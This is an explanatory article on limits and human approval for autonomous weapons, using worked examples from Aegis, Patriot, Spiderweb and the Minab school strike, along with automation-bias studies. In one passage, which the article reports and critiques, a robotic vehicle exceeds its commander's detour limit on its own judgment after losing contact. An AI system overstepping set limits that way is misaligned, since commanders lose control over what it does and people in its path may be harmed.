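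For decades, crews on US Navy cruisers and destroyers have programmed Aegis, the combat system that connects a ship's radar to its missiles, with if-then rules called doctrine statements. Each rule lists features of a radar track, such as speed, altitude, heading, range and identification signal, and the action to take when a track matches. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires at a matching track unless somebody stops it.

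The Navy does not publish its thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. A rule might allow automatic fire at anything within 20 km that flies towards the ship below 30 metres at more than 250 metres per second. Airliners do not fly like that, so a crew could leave the rule active near a civilian air route. The rule would not cover a missile diving from high altitude, so the crew would need another rule or a human decision for that case. The crew could use broader rules in open ocean than in a strait with heavy airliner traffic overhead.

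Rules for automatic fire do not limit what a crew fires manually. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 after the ship's captain gave permission to fire. SIPRI cites the incident as an example of under-trust, in which operators ignore or override useful information from a machine. Better rules for automatic fire would not have saved the airliner, so the depot's limits, at least on area and force, should also apply to manual launches.

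### The exposure sum

Commanders can estimate how much a limit helps by counting the harmless objects that the weapon will encounter. Suppose that four an hour enter the depot's area, including friendly drones, light aircraft and large birds, and that the battery mistakes one in 200 for a target and fires. The expected number of unintended engagements is:

4 × 1/200 = 0.02 an hour, or 0.24 in a 12-hour watch.

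That is about one every four watches. If the crew activates the battery only during alerts, and alerts fill one hour of the watch, the expected number falls to 0.02, or one every 50 watches. The number falls because the software has fewer opportunities to make a mistake, not because it is more accurate.

The calculation holds only if traffic and the error rate stay constant, each object gives the battery one opportunity to err, and nobody calls the interceptor off in time. The figure of one in 200 has to come from tests under conditions like those at the real site. Conditions are most likely to change during an alert, because friendly aircraft take off and jamming degrades the sensors. If traffic triples during the alert and the error rate doubles, the expected number for that hour is 0.12, which is six times the original estimate and half the figure for a whole watch under normal conditions.

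The risk also depends on whether errors are independent. If they are, an average of 0.02 errors an hour gives about a 21 per cent chance of at least one in a 12-hour watch. But if the battery always misreads one model of friendly drone, errors could arrive in clusters with the same long-run average. Most watches would then pass without error, but on a bad day the battery might shoot down four friendly drones in a row. A cap on engagements is useful against such clusters, which an average does not reveal.

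The same method shows what the depot gains and loses by moving the line on the map. If harmless aircraft cross the area in straight lines from all directions, the number entering a circle is proportional to its radius. The table assumes that each interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Furthest interception | Chances to hit each attacker | Attackers that get through | Expected unintended engagements in 12 hours |
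|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 km | 3 | 0.8% | 0.24 |
| 2 km | 2 | 4% | 0.15 |
| 1 km | 1 | 20% | 0.07 |

On these numbers, limiting the battery to alerts is a much better trade-off than shrinking the area, because it cuts unintended engagements by more than 90 per cent and leaves all three chances to hit. But it depends on good warning. If 5 per cent of attacks arrive without an alert, the battery will be off for them, which is worse for the depot than moving the line to 2 km. A commander with poor warning might prefer the smaller area.

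### What an area limit leaves open

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an article that argues for a treaty, reports that a swarm of ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The attack was a Ukrainian test that became public only in 2026. The claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

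A manufacturer has reasons to make a weapon sound effective, and two reported deaths do not show that it would kill everyone in an area or that it could spare anyone. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the main limit was the boundary, and anyone inside it whom the software recognised as a person could become a target. That might include a medic, a wounded soldier or a farmer crossing the field. The commander could justify such an attack only by knowing that nobody protected was there and that nobody would become protected before the last drone struck. The second condition is very hard to meet because the first drone may wound people whom the next one could hit.

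The test also weakens one argument for a ban. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines, and it has since argued that a ban would work best if governments agreed to it before anyone developed more. Although one test doesn't amount to routine use, governments can no longer assume that a ban would come before the first deaths.

In July 2026, a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its Russian operators had apparently programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Forensic analysis showed that it flew without a link to an operator and steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

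On this account, the software could kill people without misidentifying them as targets. A boundary around the petrol station would not have helped if the building was inside it, and a boundary that applied only to the final attack would not have covered a crash on the way. The ICRC's limit on target types would have ruled out the mission, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature. A ban on use near civilians would also have ruled it out. The depot's limits on area and surroundings must therefore cover an interceptor's whole flight, not just the point where it meets its target.

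### Do tight limits defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Some researchers think armies would lose most of the value of autonomous systems by controlling them closely. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit what they can do in order to satisfy demands for human control. They argue that direct control gives up the advantage of speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would rather treat machines as many Western armies say they treat junior officers. The commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to achieve that result.

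Hepworth and colleagues still want constraints on what the machine does, but they disagree with the approach described here about what should happen when a constraint interferes with the mission. In their fictional example, an unarmed robotic vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, and the vehicle's message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted to save the soldier's life and avoid delay. The commander later approves, and they count the decision as a success.

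This was probably the right decision for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the patient. But the same reasoning is dangerous in a weapon. Suppose an interceptor is meant to protect the depot, its target has flown over the town, and its radio has failed. If the interceptor may set aside a limit to serve its purpose, it will break the limit in the situation the commander set it for.

The commander could have avoided the problem by writing a second limit in advance. The vehicle would need approval for any detour of more than 5 per cent, but could take one of up to 10 per cent if it lost contact. It would have taken the same route, and the commander would have known beforehand how large a detour it might take. Nobody can foresee every obstacle, so some missions will still fail that a machine with more discretion would have completed. For weapons, tighter limits are usually worth those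 failures.

The objection is also stronger against some limits than others. The ICRC lists the military benefits that supporters claim for autonomous weapons: faster targeting, control of an area without soldiers present, attacks that continue under jamming, and more weapons with fewer operators. Limits on target type and area mostly preserve the speed and the resistance to jamming. A cap on engagements reduces a swarm's usefulness more, and a ban on use near civilians can rule out a whole mission.

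The hardest case is a limit on speed. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed so that people can intervene. A drone searching for tanks can often wait for an answer, but the battery defending the depot cannot when dozens of attackers arrive together.

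## Where a human must approve, and what happens when contact is lost

An officer who can't approve every shot may still be able to approve the mission or a group of targets. The earlier a person decides, the more can change before the weapon strikes. If the radio is jammed or broken, the officer may no longer be able to withdraw the approval if the situation changes.

### Four places for a human decision

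A person can approve the mission, choose the target or release the weapon, and may still be able to abort the attack after release. Strictly speaking, the ability to abort is a veto rather than an authorisation, because the attack continues if nobody acts.

| Decision | What the person at the depot can know | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mission approval | The kind of attack to expect, friendly flight plans, whether the road is closed | Almost everything, including which aircraft turn up |
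| Choice of target | The object's speed, course and identification signal | The object turns away, or a radio call reveals that it is friendly |
| Weapon release | The latest track and the predicted meeting point | The target flies towards houses while the interceptor is in the air |
| Abort window | Anything that the sensors and radio report during the flight | Whatever happens after the last moment when an abort still works |

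The Phalanx gun has protected US Navy ships from close threats since 1980. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a person normally controls the gun directly but can switch on an automatic mode if more threats arrive than people can track. Nobody then approves individual targets, so the human decision comes earlier, when the operator switches on the automatic mode. Operators of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, mostly flew it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security.

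An operator can abort an interception only up to a certain point before impact. If the depot's duty officer needs five seconds to notice a problem and press the button, and the interceptor needs three seconds to turn away, the officer can do nothing about a problem that appears in the last eight seconds. At the start of those eight seconds, the interceptor and its target are still 880 metres apart. Some weapons cannot be aborted at all after launch. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that would look for its target after launch and that nobody could overrule.

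A later decision uses better information, but it leaves less time to think and depends more on the radio. The depot can require human approval at several points. The commander might approve the alert, and the officer might choose the targets and keep a veto while the interceptors fly.

### Consent, silence and two-person approval

Under approval by consent, the weapon waits until a person agrees. Under approval by silence, it goes ahead after a set time unless a person objects. The two work almost identically when the officer has time to examine everything. When the officer is overloaded, the weapon may wait too long under approval by consent, or go ahead without review under approval by silence.

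Suppose the battery is tracking 11 attackers and one friendly drone. The officer has time to examine three of the 12 objects, picks them at random and judges each correctly. Under consent, the battery leaves the other nine alone, and on average 8.25 of them are attackers. Under silence, it fires at all nine, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the friendly drone is among them. Consent is therefore safer when most of the traffic is harmless, while silence protects the depot better in a mass attack, provided there is little below that falling wreckage could hurt.

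Silence is also hard to interpret, because the battery receives no objection whether the officer agrees, has fainted or has a frozen screen. An enemy could also let a strike go ahead by jamming the veto. If the depot uses approval by silence, the battery should first have to confirm that its warning reached a working screen and that somebody is sitting there. Once contact is lost, silence should no longer count as approval.

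Two-person approval is best known from nuclear weapons. American officers who launch land-based nuclear missiles work in pairs, and neither can launch alone. This guards against a single officer who is mistaken, disloyal or unwell. However, the rule applies only to carrying out a launch order, and an American president can give that order without anyone else's agreement.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to American flexibility about human approval. Horowitz quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting,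 which one senator had proposed in a separate bill. The draft's ban is narrower than the 2022 promise, which also covered actions critical to informing the president's decision.

A second approver at the depot could reduce wrongful approvals but would also add wrongful refusals. If each officer wrongly approves one harmless object in 50, and their errors are independent, both will approve only one in 2,500. But two officers looking at the same mislabelled radar track do not make independent errors, so the real figure could be much closer to one in 50. Either officer can also refuse, so if each independently refuses one real attacker in 20, the pair will refuse almost one in ten.

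Two-person approval is a poor fit for single shots at fast drones. It suits decisions that are rare, have large consequences and can wait a minute, such as switching an air-defence battery to automatic mode before an attack.

### The depot's time budget

An attacker arrives 120 seconds after the battery detects it at 6 km. The software takes 15 seconds to classify it, and the crew reserves 40 seconds for the interceptor's flight:

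120 − 15 − 40 = 65 seconds for human decisions.

An officer who takes 20 seconds over each decision can approve three engagements a minute. If 12 attackers arrive at once, approving every engagement would take four minutes, so one officer could not approve each one in time.

The 40-second reserve includes some margin. An interceptor that launches with 40 seconds left meets the attacker after about 18 seconds, 1.1 km from the depot. But the margin is too small for a fourth approval. The officer would finish it 95 seconds after detection, and the interceptor would meet the attacker less than 700 metres from the depot, which is inside the 800-metre mark and therefore too late.

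Waiting for approval also leaves the battery less time for repeat shots. If an approval covers repeat shots at the same attacker, the battery has time to launch two interceptors at each of the first two attackers the officer approves as targets, but only one at the third. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, the first two attackers each have a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the third has a 20 per cent chance.

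The depot has several options. The table assumes that 12 attackers strike at once, that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others, that another is launched immediately after a miss, and that no more than three are used against each attacker.

| Arrangement | Average number that get through | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One officer approves each target | 9.3 | Nine attackers face no interceptor |
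| Four officers approve three targets each | 1.1 | Four trained people must always be at their screens |
| One officer approves each target, with detection at 14.75 km | 0.4 | The depot needs sensors far outside its fence |
| One officer approves all 12 as a group | 0.5 | A friendly aircraft could be in the group |
| The battery launches unless the officer objects | 0.1 | The officer can check only two objects before the first interceptors strike |

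Adding officers is the simplest solution, but the number needed rises with the size of the attack. Forty attackers would require 14 officers, who would also have to divide the targets among themselves without missing any or checking any twice. These officers would have almost nothing to do for most of the year.

With earlier detection, a single officer can stay in charge of every shot. Twelve decisions, classification and the flight reserve take 295 seconds in total, during which an attacker covers 14.75 km. Detecting low-flying drones that far away is hard because hills and buildings hide them. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, an article on Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields, Weaver (2025) says a base would have seconds of warning of a low-altitude swarm. He suggests keeping small patrol drones in the air to spot attackers a kilometre from a base. At the 100 km/h he imagines for the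 swarm, that would give 36 seconds of warning, which is less than the depot sets aside for classification and flight alone.

Group approval works well, but only if the attackers arrive together. The officer makes one decision about 12 drones flying as a group, and the battery may then engage those 12 tracks and no others. Even if the decision took 40 seconds instead of 20, there would still be time for two shots at each drone. The battery would still count as semi-autonomous, because the Directive accepts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a target group. If the drones instead come from six directions over ten minutes, approving all of them in advance amounts to approving a type of target.

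Supervised autonomy is most useful against that kind of attack. Weaver, who runs a company that develops cheap autonomous drones, argues that only an automated defence could engage dozens or hundreds of attackers within a few seconds. He says its weapons must not do much collateral damage, because false positives are inevitable. The depot could allow automatic launches against drones only and require human consent for everything else. It could also follow the Phalanx model, in which an officer approves each target but switches the system to automatic when more than three attackers arrive.

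In automatic mode, the first interceptors strike about 48 seconds after launch, so the officer has time for two 20-second checks. The software should put the most doubtful tracks at the top of the screen, because an officer who starts with the clearest attackers will waste both checks.

The operating limits also affect these results. If the battery may launch only 12 interceptors before the officer confirms what it hit, it can fire only once at each attacker, and an average of 2.4 will get through. The crew has to decide whether to keep the cap and accept that many hits on the depot, or have the officer use one of the two checks to raise it.

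### What a weapon should do when the link fails

Approval to attack a target is hard to withdraw once the communication link fails. A weapon needs instructions for lost contact before it leaves, because nobody can send them later. The main choices are to return, hold fire, disarm, or continue only against a target that a person has already approved.

Returning home when contact is lost suits a reconnaissance drone or a loitering munition that can land. It needs enough fuel, and a way to navigate if the enemy is also jamming satellite signals. An enemy may be able to follow it home, and friendly air defences may shoot at it if they can't receive its identification signal.

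A weapon that holds fire keeps moving or waits in place until contact resumes. The delay does little harm when a ground vehicle can sit behind a wall for an hour, but if one of the depot's interceptors holds fire, the attacker gets through.

If a weapon loses contact after an operator has approved a target, continuing the attack preserves the operator's decision, provided the weapon can still recognise that target. This works well for a parked bomber. But if an approved truck drives into a village, the operator would probably want to reconsider, even if it is still the same truck.

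Disarming the weapon protects people on the ground from its explosive, though the falling aircraft may still endanger them. Disarming also lets an enemy who can jam the link defeat the weapon without shooting at it.

A system can also carry out these choices in sequence. An interceptor might continue against its approved target for a few seconds, then disarm and fly to an empty field. Wood and colleagues also note that members of a swarm may lose contact with the rest of the swarm or with its leader. Suppose 20 drones may attack two targets in total and keep count by radio. If the radio fails and each drone starts its own count, the swarm could attack 20 targets without any drone detecting a breach. It would be safer to authorise only two of the drones to attack, once each, before launch.

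### The 2012 rule and the 2023 text

American policy once had an explicit rule for lost links. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles and aircraft, or integrated with them, would not select and engage new targets after communications degraded or failed. The weapons could still engage targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The rule was not absolute, because senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the policy.

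The 2023 text dropped that sentence, but its other provisions indirectly have a similar effect. A drone designed to find its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless an exemption applies. Like any other weapon, it must also complete an attack within its commander's intentions, or else stop or get human input.

The 2012 wording was easier to test, because an engineer could cut the link in a trial and see whether the drone chose a new target. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the makers and users intend. If a software fault caused a jammed drone to lock on to a different tank, it would have broken the 2012 rule but might still count as semi-autonomous. It should fail its tests either way, though the 2023 text no longer specifies the test of cutting the link.

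The 2023 text may be stricter for supervised weapons such as the depot's battery in automatic mode. By definition, their operators must be able to intervene and end engagements even when the weapon fails, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. If a cheap jammer can stop the duty officer from calling off an interceptor, the battery hardly meets that definition. An interceptor that stops by itself would reduce the danger, but the text leaves unclear whether an automatic stop counts as an operator's intervention. Anyone drafting a lost-link rule for an American weapon should write it out rather than rely on the definitions.

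### An authority that lapses after 10 seconds

One way to write such a rule is to make the authority to strike expire. Suppose the battery sends each interceptor a signal every second, and each valid signal renews its authority for 10 seconds. If a timer on the interceptor counts 10 seconds without a valid signal, the interceptor disarms, preferably through a circuit that its guidance software can't override, and heads for the empty field.

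An interceptor travelling at 60 metres per second flies 600 metres in the 10 seconds after the link fails, and nobody can call it off during that time. If a friendly helicopter appears just after the failure, the officer can only warn its pilot. The crew therefore has to treat the next 600 metres of every interceptor's path as a place where it may strike.

A shorter period reduces that distance but makes jamming more effective:

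| Authority lapses after | Distance flown without control | The interceptor can still reach a target within |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 120 m | 220 m |
| 10 seconds | 600 m | 1,100 m |
| 30 seconds | 1,800 m | 3,300 m |

The right-hand column is longer because the attacker is flying towards the interceptor. An interceptor that launches as soon as the software classifies the attacker needs about 48 seconds to reach it. With a 10-second lapse, jamming will save the attacker if it begins in the first 38 seconds and lasts more than 10 seconds. With a 30-second lapse, it must begin in the first 18 seconds and last more than 30.

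The interceptor must also check that each signal is valid. If it accepted any signal on the right frequency, an enemy could record one and replay it to keep a stray interceptor armed. Each signal therefore needs a code that the enemy can't forge and a number or time that the interceptor will accept only once. The timer has to run on the interceptor because a command to disarm might never arrive.

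Losing contact weakens some operating limits more than others. The interceptor can still check its position against the line on the map, but it can't receive a guard's report that a bus has just driven past the roadblock. That is a reason to let it operate only briefly without contact near the road, and perhaps for longer over empty ground.

### How jamming encourages onboard autonomy

A weapon that aborts its attack when it loses contact with its operator gives the enemy a reason to jam it. Designers can respond by guiding the weapon through a cable, which keeps the operator in control but limits its range and movement, or by letting it complete the attack on its own.

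Many drones are being built to continue their mission when they lose contact with the operator. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, which takes over near the target when the operator loses the link. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones advertises a module that keeps targeting precise under jamming, even if the target is moving. Wood and colleagues call this a fail-safe because it allows the mission to continue, but under the Senate draft, a "fail-safe" mechanism must enable manual control. A drone that continues under jamming could meet the first definition and still break the Senate draft's rule, so a contract that uses the term should specify which meaning applies.

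It is harder to establish how well onboard software chooses targets. Hanwha Aerospace's Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, can reportedly lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without input from its operator, using software trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues point out that these images would make less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough. But running time is a weak measure, because 800,000 varied photographs could teach the software far more than ten hours of film of one tank on one road. Buyers would learn more from the software's error rate in smoke and snow, or against civilian vehicles.

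Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, is the best-documented case of a plan for drones losing contact. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and trucked 117 of them close to the airfields. The drones apparently communicated over mobile phone networks, which Russia could have jammed or switched off. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* states that some drones lost the signal and switched to a planned route using AI, and that their warheads went off automatically on contact with a specific target.

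That statement has led some people to call the drones fully autonomous, but the other evidence points to a more limited role for the software. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) attributes the navigation to ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists, which kept drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost contact. Weaver found no support for claims of full autonomy. In the released footage, the drones flew at about 10 metres per second although their frames could reach 40, as expected if people were steering over a slow connection. With an autonomous swarm, 20 drones could have launched at once, leaving the defenders no time to react. Janes also thought operators had probably taken manual control near the aircraft.

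The operators also seem to have known their targets before take-off. The head of the security service told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that each operator had a specific aircraft and a model of the terrain around it. If this is accurate, a drone that lost its signal on the way was continuing towards a target a person had already chosen, which the 2012 American rule would have allowed. It is unclear what such a drone would have done if its bomber had moved.

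The results don't show how well the fallback worked, because they don't separate the drones that people steered from those that had lost contact. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while Janes could confirm 12 destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged.

If the Ukrainian account is right, Russia's V2U needs no operator, whereas Spiderweb's software apparently filled gaps in human control. Just Security dates the V2U's deployment to February 2025 and reports that its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible. A lost-link rule would do little to restrain a weapon that doesn't need a link, so any restraint would have to come from limits its users set before launch.

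The case of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what a weapon did. The missing data link is consistent with both a drone that selected its own targets and one that homed in on a target a person had selected before the connection ended. The manufacturer's denial does not settle the matter, since users may not have followed its instructions. Investigators would need to know when each target was selected and when the last signal arrived. The Senate draft would require American systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, which would provide the first of these. The same log should include the time of the last valid signal.

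### Is an earlier human decision enough?

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the Directive for the 2023 edition, thinks people worry too much about losing contact. In his view, human judgment means an informed decision before the use of force, with a person accountable for it. If a commander authorises an attack and an operator launches a missile that finds its target with AI, he argues, humans have still exercised judgment, just as they do with the radar-guided missiles that air forces already use. He would drop the phrase "in the loop" because it implies constant supervision, which many ordinary weapons don't have either.

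Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can recall, and a rule requiring continuous control would prohibit many of them. The rule could also make things worse, since an older missile with a cruder seeker might comply with it no better and hit the wrong aircraft more often.

The argument gets weaker as the weapon spends more time and covers more ground between the decision and the strike. At the depot, about four harmless objects enter the area each hour. An average of 0.06 arrive during an interceptor's 55-second flight, so the officer has nearly always seen everything in the area before launch. The average rises to 1.3 during a 20-minute alert in automatic mode, and would be 24 during a six-hour patrol. The officer makes only one decision in each case, so the decision to authorise a patrol would also cover those 24 objects, which nobody had seen when the officer made it.

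Horowitz's examples become harder in the same way. After the missile, he imagines an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a piloted fighter and has permission to attack any enemy bombers it identifies. He would hold the commander who approved the mission responsible, but the commander has approved a type of target and does not know which aircraft will match it. Horowitz considers an autonomous tank harder still because it could meet so many different situations and targets, and he expects it to need a narrower mission and much more human oversight. As a rule of thumb, he finds autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

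Accountability also serves a different purpose from control. Knowing who approved the mission helps a court or a superior officer after a bad strike, and may make commanders more careful beforehand. It does not help the pilot of a friendly aircraft that takes off ten minutes after the approval. That pilot's safety depends on whether the approval has expired, whether the weapon's limits exclude the aircraft, and whether anyone can still reach the weapon by radio.

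## Making human approval a real check

If software misidentifies a friendly aircraft as hostile, requiring an officer's approval protects the pilot only if the officer could spot the mistake and would then refuse. Officers may see only the software's conclusion, or expect trouble for rejecting it. Even well-informed officers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

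### What an approver needs

Time is the most obvious requirement, and the depot's duty officer runs out of it after three targets. But more time does not help an officer who has no other evidence to check. If the battery labels a radar track "attack drone" and the screen shows only that label, the officer can do little except agree. A camera picture, a friendly flight plan or a call to a neighbouring unit could expose an error, because each may be right when the radar is wrong.

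The officer also has to know what mistakes the software tends to make and to have practised on examples of them, because someone who sees only correct recommendations in training mostly learns to agree with them.

Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse a target without being punished. If a lieutenant can approve a target alone but has to telephone a colonel to reject one, the lieutenant will reject fewer. A commander can also put pressure on officers by questioning every refusal and never an approval. The Pentagon's November 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment puts similar pressure on senior officials. Refusals should still be reviewed, and an officer who keeps rejecting real attackers as targets needs retraining, because the depot could be destroyed if this happens repeatedly.

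American policy covers part of this. The Department of Defense requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must take and which the system will take
- give transparent feedback on the system's status
- provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off

A related provision calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. A screen could meet the three interface requirements and still mislead the officer, because none of them covers the age of the information, the software's confidence or any evidence against the target. At the depot, a good screen would show all of these beside the recommendation and make refusing as easy as approving.

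The Directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Software that only proposes targets to people may therefore fall outside the interface rules, even though a reviewer may depend on it more than on any part of the weapon. The software's designers decide much of what that reviewer can notice. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that developers bear responsibility for the actions of the AI systems they create.

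### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known military failures of this kind predate modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too. If the crew had waited,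 the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation for the accident. The crew trusted a wrong classification, but they had little independent information to challenge it with. In the second accident, the human action was also hardly a decision to shoot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an order to bring the launchers to readiness led to a launch because the battery was in automatic mode.

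A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic operating method that relied on operators trained to trust the software. That method suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

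A small error rate matters a lot at that ratio. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. An operator who believed every alarm would usually have been right, but would have fired at about four friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this.

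### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory studies can separate the effect of bad advice from that of broken radios and missing equipment. Mary Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, described tests of an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators had to choose which missile to send to a new target. When the software gave more help by recommending a missile, it saved them work but also discouraged them from checking, and they made significantly worse choices if the recommendation was wrong.

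Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

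The participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's. Asking reviewers to record an independent judgment first is a common suggestion for reducing automation bias, but it did not protect these participants. They could not look at the image again, so they had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's confident answer. A reviewer who can return to the evidence might do better.

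Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a much larger group in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied what they told participants about each source's performance in testing. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more.

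The curve is only weak evidence that a short introductory course is the worst amount of training for the depot's officers. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge rather than assigning them to courses, so other differences between the groups could explain the curve. Their participants were also members of the public, not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers.

A 2025 medical trial gives some reason to doubt that general AI training is enough. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group's diagnostic scores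 averaged about 85 per cent, and the second group's about 73 per cent.

The trial was small, and reading a case file is different from responding to an incoming drone. But it shows that people with expertise, AI training and the freedom to ignore the system can still become less accurate when it makes mistakes. Practice at finding a system's particular errors might work better than general lessons about AI, though none of these four studies tested that directly.

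### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. Other counts exceed 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

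American investigators preliminarily concluded in March that the United States was responsible for the strike on a school in Iran, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. AP (2026) reported no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, and the Pentagon had still not published the investigators' findings in late October.

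AI contributed to the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System software to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell, 2026) puts at ten times the rate before Maven. According to the New York Times report, Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven but does not directly create targets.

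Maven's handling of the school is less certain. The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed people involved in the unpublished inquiry. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still listed the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack. Some staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted these recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

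*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, gives more of Bloomberg's account. Builders seem to have finished walling the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls and a football pitch. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The headline overstates this evidence, which comes from unnamed officials and describes several failures.

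Other reports put more weight on human decisions. CNN's sources, cited by KEYT, said that for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to verify the information again. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people outright, and adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless somebody compared old and new satellite pictures.

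These accounts can all be true. An old error in the database could have carried over into Maven's recommendations, and reviewers working from the same records could have missed it. Nothing public shows that the software misread a picture of the school or launched the attack by itself, and Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell note that officials have not publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, a person's approval does not show that anybody checked the target properly.

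In a March letter quoted by Common Dreams, members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. To answer them, investigators would need to know who approved the target, what that person saw and how long the review took.

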